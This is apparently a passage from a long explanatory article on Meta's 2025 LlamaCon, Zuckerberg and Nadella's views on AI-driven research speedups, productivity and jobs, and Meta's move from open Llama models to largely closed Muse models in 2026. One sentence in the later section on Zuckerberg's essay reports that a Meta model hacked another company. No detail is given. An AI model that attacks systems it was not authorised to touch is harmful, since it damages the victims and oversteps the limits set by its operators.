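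His best evidence came from Meta's advertising business, which had once tried to automate experiments on how it ranks ads by having a system study past results and propose new experiments. But Meta's engineers already had more good ideas than they could test. Each test used computing power and needed hundreds of thousands or millions of people to give a reliable result, so even three and a half billion users were not enough to try everything. Zuckerberg concluded that the AI would be "even marginally useful" only if its average idea was better than the best human ideas, which were the ones that got tested.

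That condition is too strict if someone can judge ideas before testing them. The AI's average idea could then be poor, as long as its best ones were better than the weakest human idea that would otherwise be tested. But if nobody can tell a good idea from a bad one without a test, Zuckerberg is roughly right, and many mediocre suggestions would waste the available tests.

His point about data centres is also incomplete. AI researchers find ways to get more out of the chips they already have, and they don't have to wait for a new building to do so. This work still depends on experiments, which use chips, so a shortage of computing power would slow it but not stop it.

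In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

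If the estimate is right, AI is already accelerating AI research, as the argument for an intelligence explosion requires, but so far by much less than Patel's scenario assumes. Meta took 26 months to get from Llama 1 to Llama 4. At twice the speed, that would take 13 months. To do it in two months, Meta would have to work 13 times as fast. This result fits well with Zuckerberg's view that the effect is real but other limits slow it down. The pace may not stay at double.

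### Would it take 50 years?

Zuckerberg was similarly cautious about the wider economy when he talked to Nadella. He acknowledged a lot of hype, and said that if AI was going to raise productivity massively, this "needs to be reflected in major increases in GDP". He expected this to take "multiple years, many years", according to the news agency AP (2025), and asked Nadella what signs of progress to look for in the meantime.

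Nadella answered by comparing AI to electricity, which he said had been available for about 50 years before factories worked out how to reorganise around it. Engadget quoted him as saying that "the world needs a new factor of production", the economists' term for a basic input such as labour, land or machinery. He thought AI could become one but still had to deliver a real change in productivity. That would take new software and "management change", because people would have to work differently.

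The history illustrates his point. Many factory owners at first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same overhead shafts and belts, so machines still had to stand where the shafts could reach them. The large gains came later, when each machine had its own small motor and owners could arrange the factory floor in the order of the work. A company that gives its engineers a coding assistant but keeps the same meetings, approvals and release schedule is still at the first stage, and can expect a gain similar to the 8% in the earlier example.

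"We're all investing as if it's not going to take 50 years," Zuckerberg replied, adding that he hoped it wouldn't. Engadget reported that he was laughing, while SiliconANGLE wrote that he seemed "a tad concerned". He had reason to be, because AI chips become outdated within a few years, whereas a factory's electric wiring could last for decades. Companies would have to replace their chips many times before a 50-year payoff arrived.

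AI has not yet met Zuckerberg's test. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November 2026, that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%. Most of the money goes on imports, which do not count towards GDP. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. This increase comes mostly from spending, and would occur even if the data centres never made anyone more productive. Furman called the signs of actual productivity gains "debatable and not large".

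Nadella's comparison with electricity is hard to test because it predicts this kind of delay. Figures would be weak after a few years if AI resembled electricity, but also if it were never going to raise productivity much. The evidence from programming favours the comparison with electricity, since METR's and Meta's results both improved within about a year. But programming is unusually easy to reorganise around AI, because programmers build their own tools and can test the results quickly.

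### What about engineers' jobs?

GeekWire noted that neither man directly addressed on stage what AI-written code would mean for their companies' engineers. The week before, Microsoft had published a report on the future of work in which every worker becomes an "agent boss" who manages a fleet of AI agents, but the company did not say then how many such workers it would need.

Zuckerberg did discuss jobs with Patel, arguing that AI would increase the demand for workers for the foreseeable future. His example was customer support. Meta has never seriously considered offering its users phone support, because staffing the lines would cost $10 billion to $20 billion a year. If AI could handle 90% of the calls and pass the rest to people, the cost might fall to a tenth of that. Meta could then afford the service, and it would hire more support staff than it has today.

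The arithmetic works for Meta because it would be starting a new service. If AI takes over 90% of the work at a company that already employs 1,000 people to answer calls, the company needs ten times as many calls to keep them all busy. Some services might grow that much if they became cheap enough, but most people do not want to phone their bank ten times as often. Zuckerberg also said that in ten years AI might be able to handle every call, in which case even Meta's new service would need no one to answer the phone.

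His other example was truck driving. He said that people had expected self-driving vehicles to eliminate truck-driving jobs, but that there were more such jobs than 20 years earlier. This is weak support for his argument, because people still drive nearly all trucks. The forecast of automation was premature, so we can learn little from it about what happens to jobs once automation arrives.

The case of software engineers probably falls somewhere between those of Meta's phone lines and the bank's. Companies want many programs they cannot afford, so cheaper code should lead them to order more. Whether they order enough to keep all the engineers employed depends on how fast AI improves and how much of the work besides coding it learns to do.

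Microsoft cut more than 2,000 jobs in Washington state in May 2025, shortly after LlamaCon. Software engineers held over 40% of those jobs, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Is Coding at Microsoft and It's Writing Nearly a Third*. Microsoft said it was streamlining its operations and removing layers of management, and did not link the cuts to AI. The timing drew attention because of Nadella's 30% figure for AI-written code, but engineers already made up a large part of Microsoft's workforce, so they would probably have accounted for a large share of any cuts.

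## How was the event received, and what did Meta do next?

Before LlamaCon, several AI researchers told TechCrunch that they hoped for a reasoning model to compete with OpenAI's o3-mini, according to an article that BusinessGhana republished. Meta released neither a reasoning model nor a new general-purpose Llama model. Alibaba had presented Qwen3, an open model that could reason, the evening before.

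Winkler, who reviewed the event for the German technology site heise, thought Meta could have made more of it. About 30,000 people watched the keynote online, but the number soon fell below 10,000 during Zuckerberg's talk with Ghodsi. Online viewers then had to wait five hours for the talk with Nadella, and the audience could not ask questions. Winkler found the Nadella talk superficial, though he thought Nadella seemed more technically knowledgeable than Zuckerberg and had a much more concrete vision of where language models were going.

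Winkler was also unimpressed by Zuckerberg's claim that Maverick was as good as DeepSeek's model and much smaller. Maverick was smaller, but it ranked 38th on LM Arena, while DeepSeek's model ranked seventh. Votes on that site are an imperfect measure of quality, but 31 places is a large gap. Winkler concluded that Meta, once the leader in open language models, had become one of many followers. He added that this could change quickly, since nobody a year earlier had expected Google to be in the lead.

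Some people speculated that Meta had pulled a reasoning model at the last minute, but no named source has confirmed this. In his interview with Patel, Zuckerberg said Meta was building a Llama 4 reasoning model that would "come out at some point", and he did not hint that its release was imminent.

He also said it was not a priority because people using a consumer app do not want to wait half a minute for an answer, so a generally good answer in half a second is often the better product. "We build what we want, and then we open-source it," he said. Favoring speed makes sense for an assistant inside WhatsApp, but it also helps explain the disappointment. Meta had designed Llama 4 mainly for its own apps, and developers who wanted to build coding tools or agents needed a slower, more careful model.

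### An attack on OpenAI, or an attempt to catch up?

TechCrunch argued that Meta's real motive was to beat OpenAI. Meta's new app competed with ChatGPT, and its Llama API competed with OpenAI's sales to developers. Court filings had already shown that Meta executives were once obsessed with beating GPT-4. Zuckerberg had written in a July 2024 letter that selling access to AI models was not Meta's business model, so Meta could afford to give away the kind of models OpenAI charged for.

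This theory would explain why Zuckerberg welcomed Chinese competitors. TechCrunch reported that on stage with Ghodsi he counted any lab with open models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, as an ally against labs with closed models. He called open source "sort of an unstoppable force". If the aim is to keep OpenAI from charging high prices, a free Chinese model serves it as well as a free American one.

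Kalley Huang of The Information saw the day's products as an attempt to catch up. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral had long offered both a chatbot app and an API. Meta had been working on its app for at least eight months, two months longer than it took to build Threads, its Twitter rival. Huang's reading fits the announcements better. An app and an API put Meta in the same business as OpenAI. Free models undercut that business, but Meta released no new general-purpose model that day.

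The API's one real attraction was the option to download a fine-tuned model, which Winkler called extremely practical and much more open than what OpenAI offered. Other companies already had similar services that were not limited to Llama. Llama's speed and low cost still mattered to companies such as Spotify, which had little need for a model that could solve competition mathematics.

### What became of the promised models?

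Zuckerberg told Patel that Little Llama would arrive "probably over the next few months" and that Behemoth was "coming up". Meta appears to have released neither of them, nor the Llama 4 reasoning model, though it did use Behemoth as the teacher for Scout and Maverick. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the closed model that Meta introduced in April 2026 as its first in a year. When Meta published an open-weight language model the following August, Raschka remarked in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* that this had not happened "since the good old Llama days".

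The Llama API also seems to have disappeared. Around September 2026, Meta's developer site offered a "Meta Model API" for a new family of models called Muse, and no Llama API. The site still listed Llama 3 and Llama 4, but no newer Llama models. In August, The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026) had described Llama as apparently "heading toward retirement".

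There is no sign of a second LlamaCon. Meta announced the first LlamaCon together with Connect in *Save the Date* (2025). Its *Save the Date* for 2026 invited people only to Connect, on 23 and 24 September, and promoted Muse.

### From open Llama to closed Muse

About two months after LlamaCon, Meta reorganised its AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and brought in Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. It recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Apple with pay packages, some worth several hundred million dollars, according to VentureBeat.

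On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg published a letter about "personal superintelligence", his term for AI that would be far more capable than people and would help each person pursue their own goals. He wrote that Meta wanted to share the benefits as widely as possible, but that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

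Investors asked Zuckerberg the same day whether he had changed his mind. He replied that Meta's thinking had not "particularly changed", because it had always opened some models and not others, according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* Meta had indeed kept back some versions, such as the Maverick tuned for LM Arena, but developers had been able to download its main language models since Llama 2. The letter raised a different possibility, that they would not be able to download the next one.

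On 8 April 2026, Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first model from its new division. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama. Muse Spark could reason, and it led on some health and image tests, but it was weaker at coding and at working as an agent. It was something like the model Ghodsi had asked for, but Meta did not release its parameters, so his customers could not download it. Zuckerberg said that the Muse family would also include open models.

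The letter had given safety as the reason for caution, but Meta had a commercial reason too. The Star reported that the new division prioritized models that Meta could keep proprietary and charge for, the business Zuckerberg had disclaimed in 2024. Later events suggest that safety was not the whole explanation. Six months after the launch, Meta released the parameters of what was probably a later version of Muse Spark, with extra safety training. Meta may have needed those months for the safety work, but if it was willing to publish the later version, the original was probably not too dangerous to publish in principle.

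### Muse Glimmer

Meta returned to open models on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model that can handle images and run on a laptop. Meta had distilled it from Muse Spark, a closed model. Zuckerberg had described using Behemoth in the same way, except that Meta now sold access to Muse Spark.

Glimmer addressed most of the complaints developers had made about Llama 4. Raschka pointed out that it is a "dense" model, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. It does nearly twice as much arithmetic per token as Scout, but at four bits per parameter it needs only about 15 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 55 for Scout. This makes it more practical to run at home, where memory is usually the limit. Glimmer is still too large to replace Little Llama on a phone, since a model of 8 billion parameters would need only about 4 gigabytes. Raschka also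 noted that it can take in about 131,000 tokens at once, half as many as the comparable Qwen and Google models.

The licence was a bigger change. Hugging Face (2026), the company whose site hosts most open models, reported that Glimmer was released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Apache 2.0 has no limit on the size of the user's company, no rule about naming derived models and no exclusion for Europeans, so Glimmer was more open in these respects than any Llama model had been.

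### How did Zuckerberg's view of Chinese models change?

Zuckerberg published Meta's 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone* with Glimmer. He argued that the greatest danger from superintelligence was that a few companies or governments, or the AI itself, would control it. His remedy was to give it to everyone, so that people could keep one another in check. He argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would become fairer. He also wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". This implies that Meta had stopped, which is hard to reconcile with what he had told investors a year earlier.

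At LlamaCon, Zuckerberg had divided AI labs into open and closed, which put DeepSeek and Alibaba on his side. In the essay he also divided them by country. He wanted the United States and its allies to lead in open-source AI, and he supported export controls on chips because they slow foreign labs. He mentioned China as a competitor in building power stations. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, presented the essay as a challenge to DeepSeek and to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. That is a reasonable interpretation, but Zuckerberg named no Chinese lab and wrote only of "foreign" models.

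Zuckerberg's practical advice had hardly changed since 2025, when he told developers to take the best parts of DeepSeek and Qwen. In the essay, he opposed restricting access to foreign open models, arguing that people would then have worse AI and fewer companies would control it. He also defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

His concern about China was not new either. He had discussed the security risks of Chinese models with Patel in 2025, though he seems not to have mentioned them when he praised open models on stage.

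Meta's own position had changed more. In April 2025 it could still present itself as a leader among open labs. By August 2026 it had gone 16 months without an open language model to follow Llama 4, and Chinese companies had taken the lead. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) estimated that without two American releases that October, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. A strong Qwen model had been useful to Meta when both were undercutting OpenAI, but it was less welcome once Qwen and its Chinese rivals had replaced Llama as the obvious choice.

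Zuckerberg blamed this partly on American restrictions on training data and asked the government to loosen them. He did not discuss Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed. His complaint may be justified, but Meta would also have had more influence over the open models people used if it had published some.

The essay also appeared days after one of Meta's models hacked another company, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Zuckerberg argued that wide access to hacking abilities makes everyone safer because defenders can also use them to find and repair weaknesses. This argument is more convincing over the long term than in the first weeks after a release, when defenders have to update every system and an attacker needs only one weakness. He proposed giving governments early versions of new models so they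 could start the repairs.

He also announced that Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check each release against them. This gives directors other than Zuckerberg a formal say, but he controls a majority of the shareholders' votes and can therefore decide who sits on the board.

### What did Meta open, and what did it keep?

Meta had promised in August to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Before doing so, it released the newer Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open that model. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, pointed out that opening it would gain Meta little under European law. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its rules, but not the most powerful ones. TechCrunch had suggested in 2025 that the exemption was one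 reason Meta insisted on calling Llama open source.

Meta introduced its strongest models in *Muse Wonder* (2026) on 12 October 2026 and offered them through its API. Lambert placed them behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional tests and about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Meta kept them closed, and Wang cited security and performance as the reasons, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

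In his essay, Zuckerberg had described the most dangerous scenario as labs training powerful models and keeping "them for themselves". Anyone can pay to use Muse Wonder, so it does not quite fit that description. But its customers depend on Meta in the way he warned about in 2025, when he argued against closed models.

Meta released the open version of Muse Spark three days later. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta said the model could run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, which have 512 gigabytes of memory each. The model would fit if each parameter takes up one byte, because it would then need about 816 of the combined 1,024 gigabytes. The computers would have to read only the 42 gigabytes in use for each token. At Apple's memory speed of 1.2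 terabytes per second, they could generate at most about 29 tokens a second if the two machines take turns. A dense model of the same size, which uses all its parameters for each token, would generate fewer than two.

Lambert called it the strongest American open model by a wide margin. It was still behind the best Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which had been out for two and three months. He thought it was probably Muse Spark 1.2 with the added safety training, which would have lowered its score on the Artificial Analysis index by only about one point. He expected many companies to use it anyway, because Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and ability.

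But the licence was more restrictive than Glimmer's. Products that use the model must display "Built with Muse", a rule Meta kept from Llama's licence. A company that deploys the model in products needs a separate agreement with Meta if its whole business takes in more than $20 million a month, or $240 million a year. Thousands of companies earn that much, whereas only a handful exceeded Llama's threshold of 700 million monthly users. Companies above the revenue limit may still use the model freely for internal work.

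The terms also cover the model's outputs, so Lambert thought it was unclear whether developers could safely train other models on them. Two months earlier, Zuckerberg had defended the right to learn from anything one can observe. Lambert expected many developers to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations, but a company with cautious lawyers may prefer a Chinese model with simpler terms.
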